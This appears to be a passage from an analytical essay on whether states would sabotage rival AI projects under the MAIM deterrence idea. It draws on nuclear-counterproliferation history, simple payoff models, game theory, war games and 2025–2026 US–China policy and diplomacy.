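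China could make its threat clearer by openly announcing that it would disable any project that handed AI research over to machines. American leaders would then know what to avoid, and China's reputation would be at stake. But the announcement would also encourage the United States to protect its laboratories and prepare a response. The announcement itself might violate international law, because the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as the use of force.

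American leaders might not believe a Chinese threat of sabotage. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that led to little action, so Washington could mistake a serious threat for a bluff. Mueller finds the problem more general, since American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out explicit threats over the past decade. Leaders like to keep their options open, and a rigid promise to attack would prevent that. Delaney suggests that China could show it was serious by starting with mild sabotage and gradually escalating. That could work, but only if American leaders could tell that China was behind the early attacks.

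One way around the dilemma is to let the rival government know who is responsible without telling the public. In September 2007, Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria's leaders had little doubt who had done it. Israel's silence made it easier for them to play down the raid, and they did not retaliate.

China would find it harder to attack an American laboratory this discreetly. The company would know, its customers might notice, and the laboratories' internal debates have already leaked to the press. Once the attack became public, an American president would be under pressure to respond. The United States might find it easier to keep an attack on a Chinese company from the public, since the Chinese government has more control over what its press reports and could decide to say nothing.

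### A threat nobody has announced

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter without attribution and that the saboteur is not retaliating for anything. However, Wildeford and Delaney worry about retaliation by the victim. A saboteur can disable a data centre without a retaliatory force, but it must be willing to risk the victim's response.

Their point about attribution implies that a threat could deter without anyone announcing it, and there is some precedent for this. Israel has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons, yet its enemies take them into account. Those enemies have good reason to think the weapons exist and can guess that Israel would use them if it faced destruction. A state considering a recursion could reason the same way, by asking what its rival could do and what that rival would be desperate to prevent.

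This inference is much harder to draw about AI. Israel's enemies do not need to be told that an invasion threatening its survival would be dangerous. American leaders who authorised a more automated laboratory might think of it as a commercial decision and see no reason to expect a violent response. Unlike governments that have watched nuclear tests, they would also have no example to learn from. An unspoken threat can restrain them only if they have already imagined it.

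If a state presses on with a dangerous project, Hendrycks and Khoja also want its rivals to escalate their interventions to communicate their growing discomfort and show that they are prepared to go further. An anonymous attacker could not do this, because the state has to know who is attacking it to negotiate or judge how much worse the attacks might become. Sabotage can disrupt a project without attribution, but the more orderly form of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend needs at least private attribution.

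### What governments have done about weapons programmes

The closest historical evidence on whether leaders would carry out the threat comes from attempts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the main cases since the 1960s, governments had the motive to attack and at least some of the means, and had to decide whether to do so.

| Date | Possible attacker | Target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
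|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Not until its first test, in October 1964 | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Yes, a small arsenal | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | No | Israel bombed a suspected reactor |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran | No | Both bombed nuclear sites |
| 2026 | United States and Israel | Iran | No | Both attacked its leaders, missiles and nuclear programme |

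China in 1963 is the closest match to the situation Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because a superpower was watching a large, hostile country approach a decisive technology. The Kennedy administration studied ways to stop the Chinese programme and sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

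The United States decided not to attack China's nuclear program in 1964 partly because American officials did not expect a few Chinese bombs to change the balance of power much. A government that expected superintelligence to cancel its nuclear deterrent would have a far stronger motive to attack, so the 1964 decision is only moderate evidence that leaders would hold back over AI. But the United States held back even though attacking was much less risky than it would be today, since China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

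Five years later, China had nuclear weapons. During the border conflict of 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously and agreed to border talks that autumn. This is some evidence that even vague threats can work. But the Soviet Union did not attack, and China went on building its arsenal.

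American officers had also considered attacking the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured first-strike doctrines under President Truman, and key officers supported preventive options under President Eisenhower, according to *First Operational Requirement for Deterrence*, a set of slides on a Stanford University website. Neither president ordered an attack. Military support for preventive action is therefore a poor guide to what political leaders will approve, so whatever cyber commands may be preparing today is weak evidence that leaders would order it.

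Uncertain evidence can stop leaders from attacking even a weak target. In 2007, Israel asked the United States to bomb the Syrian site before doing so itself. President George W. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel, which felt more directly threatened, bombed it on the same evidence. An AI laboratory's internal research would usually be harder to interpret than a reactor, and governments might again differ over how much proof they need.

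No government in these cases carried out a major preventive attack on the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed great power. The cases are few, and successful covert sabotage may never have become public. According to press reports in 2017, the United States had secretly used cyber operations against North Korea's missile tests, although it is unclear how well they worked. North Korea had nuclear weapons by then, so the reports make covert sabotage of a nuclear-armed state more plausible. They provide little evidence about the higher rungs of the escalation ladder, and North Korea is not a great power.

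### The comparison with Iran

Events since September 2025 have strengthened Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran in one respect. Trump claimed that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, but eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, on a larger scale. There is now less reason to doubt that an American president would attack a rival's strategic programme more than once.

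Iran, however, could not threaten to destroy American cities in return, and its retaliation still spread across the region. By the end of March 2026, according to D'Alessandra, at least thirteen American service members and nearly 2,000 people in the region had died, energy prices had soared, and the war was reportedly costing the United States billions of dollars a day. A president would have to expect far worse from China. Colby acknowledged in August that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other because both have nuclear weapons (Liang).

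The case of Iran is also better evidence about America's willingness to carry out the threat than about China's. As long as the United States leads in AI, China's willingness matters more. Nothing in the Iranian case suggests that China would attack a stronger nuclear power to protect its position.

Iran had also promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wildeford and Delaney note that building such weapons is the red line for any country other than the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers. The United States and China have made no comparable promise about superintelligence. In attacking Iran, the United States could at least appeal to an existing rule, even if the attack itself was unlawful. If China attacked an American laboratory, it would have to introduce the rule and enforce it at the same time.

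Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rule to follow once national security officials understand the stakes. They accept that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", but argue that norms adapt to strategic realities, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Ideas about nuclear war did change quickly, but after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. There might be no comparably clear demonstration of superintelligence until it is too late for a rival to interfere.

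Preventive attacks have become somewhat more accepted since 1981, when the United States condemned Israel for bombing a reactor. By 2026 the United States had bombed nuclear sites itself and joined Israel in a much larger war. Russia, Ukraine and Iran have also made data centres familiar targets in wars already under way. Yet in its letter to the Security Council, the United States still described Iran as an imminent threat and did not claim a general right to stop dangerous programmes early. A government that attacked an American or Chinese AI company in peacetime would have to claim something close to that right or deny the attack.

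## Would the threat stop a state that believed it?

Even if American leaders were certain that China would notice an intelligence recursion and try to sabotage it, they might still allow one. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that halts its own AI programme loses essentially as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

Abecassis similarly argues that, under a standard condition for deterrence, the harm a threat imposes (which he calls its potency) must outweigh what the target hopes to gain. Under MAIM, a state may hope to gain dominance, or at least safety from a rival's dominance, and the harm may be only a delay.

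### When racing would still pay

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on what a state expects if it holds back. The state races if

(1 − *s*)*V* − *s*(*C* + *P*) > *R*

where

- *s* is the chance that sabotage keeps the state from winning;
- *V* is the value of winning;
- *C* is the investment the state loses if sabotage succeeds;
- *P* is any punishment on top of that loss;
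- *R* is the value of holding back.

The threat therefore deters the state only if *s* is greater than (*V* − *R*) / (*V* + *C* + *P*). The table gives this minimum for *V* = 100 and *C* = 5.

| Value of holding back | Minimum *s* with no punishment (*P* = 0) | Minimum *s* with punishment (*P* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| *R* = 10, a tolerable stalemate | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| *R* = −5, as bad as losing the project | 1.00 | 0.68 |
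| *R* = −40, expected defeat | None is high enough | 0.90 |

The middle row shows the case Rehman and colleagues describe. If giving up would hurt a state as much as sabotage would, racing is slightly better than stopping even when the chance of sabotage is 99%.

But MAIM requires states to give up less than they suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent bids for dominance, and a company that gives up a recursion can keep selling AI services from the same data centres, which it couldn't do if they were destroyed. A state is therefore probably closer to the top row, where denial can work, as long as its rival holds back too. Even there, sabotage has to succeed about 86% of the time, and a delay counts as success only if it makes the state lose the race.

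The bottom row assumes that a state whose project is sabotaged still avoids defeat, perhaps because the attack only delays it and it stays close to its rival. If it would be defeated anyway, the loss from failure rises by 40. The minimum is then about 72% with punishment and 97% without it, so denial alone could work, but only with a near-perfect attack.

A larger prize makes deterrence harder. If winning is worth 1,000 instead of 100, and holding back is still worth 10, a punishment of 50 deters only if the chance of sabotage is at least 94%. The punishment would have to be 700 to bring that minimum back to 58%. A government that expected its own AI to escape its control would value winning much less, so it would be easier to deter. If winning is worth 20, the stalemate is tolerable and there is no punishment, a 40% chance of sabotage is enough.

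The model also assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome. Abecassis notes that governments often avoid risks, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when racing has the better average outcome. He adds that fear or ambition could make them accept risks they would normally refuse. Caution seems more likely when the stalemate is tolerable than when leaders think they are about to lose everything.

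### What holding back depends on

A state's expectations about its rival largely determine which row of the table it is in. Suppose holding back is worth 10 if the rival also holds back and −40 if the rival goes on to win. On the table's assumptions, a 30% chance that the rival wins lowers *R* to −5, and denial alone then cannot deter the state.

Restraint is therefore less risky for a state that could stop its rival's project. This makes it more important that the threat is mutual than it seemed when we considered each threat separately. China's capacity for sabotage makes an American bid less attractive, and America's own capacity makes forgoing one less dangerous. The United States has more computing power and would probably need a smaller attack to delay China by a given amount, so the country that MAIM most needs to restrain can also hold back more safely. China is less able to stop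 an American project, so it has less reason to trust that holding back would be safe.

A government must also be able to restrain its own companies. Abecassis suggests that leaders might let private firms continue because they fear that any intervention would spoil their country's chance of winning. They might then believe the threat and still do nothing about the project that provokes it.

### Adding punishment

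Abecassis concludes that denial alone may be too weak, and that MAIM would then have to rely on threats of punishment. Such threats would be strong enough, but they would bring a much higher risk of war.

The threats would also lose some force because leaders might not carry them out. If a state sees a 10% chance of suffering 500 units of harm, its expected punishment is 50 units. To strengthen the threat, its rival has to threaten something worse or make the existing threat more believable. Either may commit the rival to a war it does not want.

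Deterrence could require more punishment as sabotage becomes less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without giant data centres. In the model's tolerable stalemate, a 90% chance of successful sabotage deters without any punishment. At 60%, deterrence requires a punishment of at least 45, and at 30%, at least 195.

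Better protection would have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

### The pressure to finish or strike first

So far *s* has been fixed, but a racing state can lower it by finishing sooner. Suppose its rival has a 20% chance each month of stopping the project for good. The rival's chance of stopping it is then 93% if the project takes twelve months, 74% if it takes six and 49% if it takes three.

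With a tolerable stalemate and no punishment, the threat would deter a state from a twelve-month project but not a six-month one. With a punishment of 50, it would also deter the state from a six-month project, but not a three-month one. A state that could shorten its project enough would no longer have reason to hold back. The threat is intended to prevent reckless projects, but it could lead a state to save time by doing less safety testing.

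Mazarr points out that a state that wins the race before its rival attacks could use its superintelligence to prevent the attack. The model counts punishment only if sabotage succeeds, because a state that had already won might also be able to prevent punishment.

The rival can reason the same way. If it will lose the ability to attack once the project succeeds, it has to attack earlier, when its evidence is weaker. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared that this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence was more stable because each side could wait, confident that it could retaliate even after being attacked.

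The racing state might also attack its rival first. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists strikes on an opponent's offensive capabilities as a possible way to protect an AI project, but warns that they could start a major war. If China prepared to sabotage an American laboratory, Washington might see reason to disable the forces involved. China would then have a reason to use those forces before losing them.

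*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of a preventive war. Others might risk nuclear war to stop a rival, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. This would be more likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. The Cuban crisis also offers some hope, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an immediate air strike and used the time to reach a bargain, but leaders might have less time to do this in an AI crisis.

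This pressure depends on a belief that someone can win suddenly. Mazarr expects gradual progress, so he is describing the danger of a world he considers unlikely. If he is right about the pace, leaders would have less reason to rush, and a trailing state less reason to attack at all. Sudden progress would strengthen the motive for sabotage and make the balance less stable. It is hard to find a pace of development that would frighten leaders enough to threaten sabotage but leave them patient enough to wait.

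### What a threat could achieve without stopping a racer

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection by arguing that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would leave less for research. Its rivals could also encourage the state to choose safer methods by reserving their most serious threats for especially risky ones, such as an intelligence recursion.

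The second argument is persuasive. Suppose a state can pursue a recursion worth 100 or a slower, human-supervised project worth 50. Without sabotage, it would choose the recursion. Now suppose its rival has an 80% chance of stopping the recursion but only a 20% chance of stopping the slower project, because it tries less hard to stop that one. If the state loses 5 when either project is stopped, the recursion is worth 16 on average and the slower project 39. The threat therefore leads the state to choose the safer project, even though the recursion is still worth more than holding back, which is worth 10.

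This works only if the rival can tell the two methods apart and will tolerate the slower one. If the rival would sabotage both equally, the state might as well choose the faster project. The rival also has to believe that the slower project will not lead to dominance, or it will eventually face the same decision about whether to attack.

The argument about costs is weaker because protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. In the example with a tolerable stalemate and no punishment, a state facing a 90% chance of sabotage values racing at 5.5, so it holds back. If it spends 10 on protection and cuts that chance to 60%, racing is worth 27, so it goes ahead even though the threat has made the project more expensive.

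Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state which protected its project while refusing transparency and negotiation would confirm its belligerent intentions. But a frightened state might protect its laboratories for defensive reasons. As part of an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure to reduce the temptation to attack. If a government followed his advice, a rival guided by MAIM might mistake its caution for a bid for dominance, particularly if the government refused inspections to keep the location of its sites secret.

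In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja show that an imperfect threat can still influence how a state develops AI. But they also say they do not believe a state would, in practice, pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a robust response. This stronger claim depends on how effective the response would be and how much the state feared falling behind.

### Mutual sabotage and mutual restraint

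A government deciding whether to race also has to consider how its rival will respond, which is the subject of game theory. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts by modelling the United States and China as players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In Root's version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. (In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice.)

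Root's result supports the claim that rivals have an incentive to sabotage each other, but it does not show that the threat would restrain them. Under MAIM, neither side bids for dominance, so neither has to carry out its threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise distinguishes between states escalating and states restraining themselves because of the threat alone.

The next table compares two simplified games with invented payoffs. In both, each state chooses whether to sabotage the other's AI development, and higher numbers are better.

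| Choices | Payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one sabotages | 4 for the saboteur, 0 for the victim | 2 for the saboteur, 0 for the victim |
| Both sabotage | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, sabotage is always the better choice, so mutual sabotage is the only equilibrium. The stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which neither state attacks, because if a state expects its rival to hold back, its payoff is 3 for holding back too and 2 for attacking. But if it expects an attack, it will attack too. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that nuclear deterrence is a stag hunt because each side can safely retaliate after an attack.

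Retaliation could turn AI sabotage into a stag hunt as well, if the victim could make the saboteur regret attacking. But the victim would have to know who attacked. If saboteurs could stay anonymous, states might keep sabotaging each other covertly, much as they do in Root's equilibrium.

Retaliation in kind may also fail against a trailing state. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. China might accept losing its own AI project if it could wreck the more advanced American one. To deter it, the United States would have to threaten something beyond AI, which again raises the risk of war.

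In Root's model, repeated play makes the competition worse, although repetition often makes cooperation easier by letting players punish a betrayal in later rounds. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes also make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once he adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control. This suggests that governments would restrain themselves more out of fear of AI itself than out of fear of each other's sabotage.

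### When shared danger encourages restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines that fear in a model without sabotage. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

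A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, which, like the stag hunt, has one equilibrium with restraint and one without.

To illustrate, let *A* = 100, *B* = 10 and *x* = 0.2, so the gain from accelerating is 27.

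| Choices | Payoffs when *c* = 25 | Payoffs when *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 55 each | 55 each |
| Only one accelerates | 57 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 52 for the faster country, −2 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 30 each | 25 each |

A small increase in the shared danger makes restraint stable, because a country no longer gains by accelerating alone. But if either country expects the other to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise verification, which would let each country check that the other was keeping to the slower pace.

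When *c* = 25 in the example, a country gains only 2 by accelerating alone. Now suppose successful sabotage cancels the acceleration, including its shared danger, and costs the country 5 in lost equipment. A 29% chance of sabotage is then enough to make acceleration unattractive, compared with 86% in the earlier model. The threshold is lower because fear of catastrophe has already removed most of the temptation to accelerate. A modest threat could therefore matter if governments were already close to choosing restraint.

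*Against racing to AGI* gives an example in which they are closer still. If neither state races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it also gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. A state therefore gains nothing by racing when its rival holds back, so even a slight risk of sabotage would then make restraint the better choice. Without that risk, any doubt about whether the rival will hold back would be enough to favour racing, because a state gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival races too. These payoffs are rough judgements about the benefits and dangers of AI, and a government that expected to gain more from winning would not share them.

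Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round, provided that the slower pace brings better returns in the meantime. Each country then has more future benefits to lose by breaking the arrangement. Those benefits matter less as AGI becomes imminent. Restraint would therefore be most fragile when superintelligence seemed close, which is when MAIM would most depend on it.

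Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that even an enormous shared danger may not restrain states already in a race. In his model, an AGI disaster harms both states equally, whichever one deploys the system. A state cannot escape the disaster by letting its rival go first, so the damage cancels out when it compares leading with following.

For example, suppose deployment costs 5, AGI has an even chance of being safe, and the second state gets nothing. Each state then prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 10, however bad the disaster would be. If the disaster would cause a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 110. When the prize is worth between 10 and 110, states race to deploy even though the expected value is negative. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss would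 be 1,000, the range extends to 1,010.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, and it counts a disaster as a loss of 100. Going first then lowers its expected loss from 60 to 40. Both states could believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them would be wrong.

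Tan's main model doesn't include sabotage, and adding it could remove the assumption that produces this result. A state that could reliably stop its rival's project could wait without sharing in a disaster caused by that project, so the size of the disaster would matter again. For the same numbers, Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, in which waiting means survival, gives a minimum prize of 110, compared with 10 in the AGI race. Effective sabotage could therefore help restrain a race, but sabotage that only delayed the rival would leave the state exposed to much the same disaster later.

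### Evidence from war games

War games are some evidence of how people respond when they can threaten or attack a rival's AI. In Abecassis's tabletop exercises, one of which was based on the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, mutual sabotage slowed AI development without stopping it. He calls this pattern stable, but it resembles Root's equilibrium more than MAIM, because the players carried out their threats and kept building.

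Physical attacks can have larger effects in these games. In at least one AI war game, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres removed much of the world's computing power. Such outcomes partly reflect the organisers' assumptions, so they are less informative than the players' choices, which at least show what people consider doing when the rules allow sabotage.

Intelligence Rising is one of the better-known games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it typically has four teams representing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. Including companies is useful for studying MAIM because a team playing a government can then discover that its own laboratories will not do what it wants.

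TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team tried to slow Chinese AI by blocking all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The episode illustrates how an attempt to hold back a rival's AI could provoke a conflict elsewhere, although the attempt was an export ban rather than sabotage. The increased danger was the moderator's judgement, and one game cannot show how often real governments would respond that way.

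Players also know that the game will end in a few hours and that nobody will die if they misjudge the risk. This could make them more willing to race or attack than real leaders would be.

A better test of deterrence would be to run the same scenario many times, with sabotage available to some groups and not to others. If the groups facing sabotage started fewer dangerous projects, the threat would have restrained them. Abecassis reports no such comparison, so we cannot tell from his exercises whether players would have raced even harder without the threat.

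## Do the United States and China act as if they were deterred?

Unlike players in a war game, who know from the rules that a rival can sabotage their AI project, real leaders have to work this out for themselves. If American and Chinese leaders had done so and held back as a result, there should be some sign of it by now. At least one government would have threatened its rival's AI projects, if only by hinting. Someone would have slowed, moved or cancelled a project for fear of attack, and some officials would describe the situation as deterrence.

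Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about nuclear deterrence in public for decades, and built submarines and silos because of it. A government might keep its threats private or give a more flattering reason for its restraint, but it would be odd if similar deterrence already existed in AI and had left no trace in speeches, budgets or buildings.

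### Aims, money and buildings

Both governments still talk as if they are trying to win. President Trump has said of relations with China that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. China's latest five-year plan, which gives AI a central place, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

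Hendrycks and colleagues warned above all against an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research. His executive order compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme is not a bid for superintelligence, so it is not the kind of project that MAIM predicts rivals would sabotage. Still, a government that expected such a bid to provoke sabotage would probably have avoided the comparison.

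Slogans about "winning" in AI are weak evidence, because winning can mean selling more software. Spending is more informative, and Mazarr describes the pace of AI investment in both countries as breakneck. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and concludes that their only constraints are financial and physical. He was not testing MAIM and could not have seen a fear that leaders kept to themselves. But if fear of sabotage were holding back much investment, an observer looking for constraints should have noticed signs of it.

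Fear of attack should also affect where and how a country builds. In 2022, China launched a National Unified Computing Power Network to pool computing power across the country. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the network's target as more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations per second) by 2025, with 60% in designated hub areas. If China lost one site, the network could move work to another. But placing most of the capacity in known hubs also helps an attacker. China began the network three years before the MAIM paper, and efficiency and a shortage of chips explain it better than fear of sabotage.

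In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller were still urging the US government to make the AI industry more resilient, so they evidently thought the government had not done enough. American AI companies have tightened security, for example by hiring former intelligence staff, but mainly to prevent spying rather than sabotage.

The closest thing to restraint at the leading laboratories is the debate among Anthropic and OpenAI employees about whether to withhold their most advanced models. The employees are reportedly worried that the models are unsafe, and they could have much the same debate even if there were no rivalry with China. If the companies did withhold the models, an outsider might mistake this concern about safety for deterrence.

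### How each side describes the race

Mazarr judges that neither government thinks the way MAIM describes. American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. He writes that, according to most reports on Chinese official perceptions, Chinese experts expect gradual competition and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and that open models, though less powerful, will bring China lasting influence abroad.

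His account of American thinking needs a qualification. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues derive a rival's motive for sabotage from nearly the same premises. But the Americans who accepted them concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting AGI first. They feared losing the race, and apparently worried much less that China would attack the United States for winning it.

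Two think-tank studies support Mazarr on China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds some truth in each of four interpretations of Chinese policy. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy focus.

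A government that does not regard AGI as decisive has little reason to risk a war over it, which makes the Chinese threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on less credible.

The Chinese view may not last, though. China is short of advanced chips, so its leaders have good reason to convince themselves that having the best model is not all that matters. If the American lead grew, or American laboratories began to produce startling military technology, they could change their minds quickly. Mazarr accepts that this could happen if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. He wrote in early 2026, before most of the year's signs of faster progress.

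Chinese security officials take military AI seriously. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). His example was AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. Both men were discussing how armed forces use AI, and neither described an American laboratory's research as a danger that China might have to stop by force.

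### A proposal to strike Chinese data centres

The most explicit public discussion in 2026 of attacking a rival's AI came from Washington. On 27 August, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, proposed that the United States consider bombing Chinese data centres. Several outlets reported the proposal in early September.

The recommendation in its executive summary is milder than the headlines. Stokes wants the government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

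*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's suggestion that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also considers military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished, but warns that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French site Developpez.com put this warning at the top of its article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

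Stokes's proposal makes it more plausible that a government afraid of losing would at least consider sabotage. A CNAS article (2025) had already included military preemption among the policies under debate in Washington, at the opposite end of the range from an AGI "Manhattan Project".

However, the proposal is evidence against existing deterrence. Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need for such action, according to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). He may not know about every classified plan, but he evidently believes that much of the preparation has yet to start. His scenario also assumes that China is ahead, whereas MAIM currently depends on China threatening sabotage while the United States leads.

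Guancha called the proposal utterly reckless, a phrase it took from the American arms analyst William Hartung. The article describes AGI as a technological hypothesis that has yet to materialise. It notes that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but adds that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. It does not suggest that China should slow its AI development or protect its data centres better.

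The Chinese video outlet 看看新闻全球眼 carried the reaction of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, to talk of attacking Chinese data centers. The headline, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), attributes such talk to American desperation.

These commentaries are for a general audience. Chinese planners may have read Stokes more carefully, and they could be cautious in private despite the public scorn. The coverage has also introduced ordinary readers in China to the idea of attacking AI data centres, which could lead to a shared understanding of the danger. So far, though, Chinese commentators have treated the threat as a sign of American recklessness or weakness, and a deterred country does not usually talk that way.

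### Are export controls a form of sabotage?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to hold back Chinese AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes these restrictions as an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. When Abecassis of MIRI asks why we do not see threats or sabotage today, he makes an exception for export controls, apparently regarding them as a milder action of the same kind.

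Export controls on chips have the same purpose as sabotage, but they don't damage what the rival already has. Its existing data centres keep running, and it has time to find other suppliers.

Coercion is also a poor description of the controls, at least where superintelligence is concerned. A government coerces a rival by setting a condition and relenting if the rival meets it. The United States has not tied the controls to a Chinese promise to avoid an intelligence recursion, and a Chinese company that wanted the most advanced chips for a harmless product would face the same restrictions. Because China would not escape the controls by holding back, they make a Chinese bid for dominance more difficult but do not deter it.

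US controls on chip exports to China go beyond ordinary competition, because they stop American companies from selling chips they want to sell. The closest precedent is probably CoCom, the committee through which Western governments limited exports of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom operated alongside nuclear deterrence for four decades without being part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also separate the two in their strategy, placing chip controls under nonproliferation and treating deterrence as another component.

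The controls show that the United States will accept some economic loss to slow a rival's AI. This modestly supports the claim about motive, though losing sales is a much smaller sacrifice than risking a war. China seems to have treated the controls mainly as a supply problem and tried to make the restricted technology itself. According to CSIS, one senior official oversees both the commission in charge of science and technology and a group that approves mergers and directs research money to "bottleneck technologies".

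### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Bessent explained that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other.

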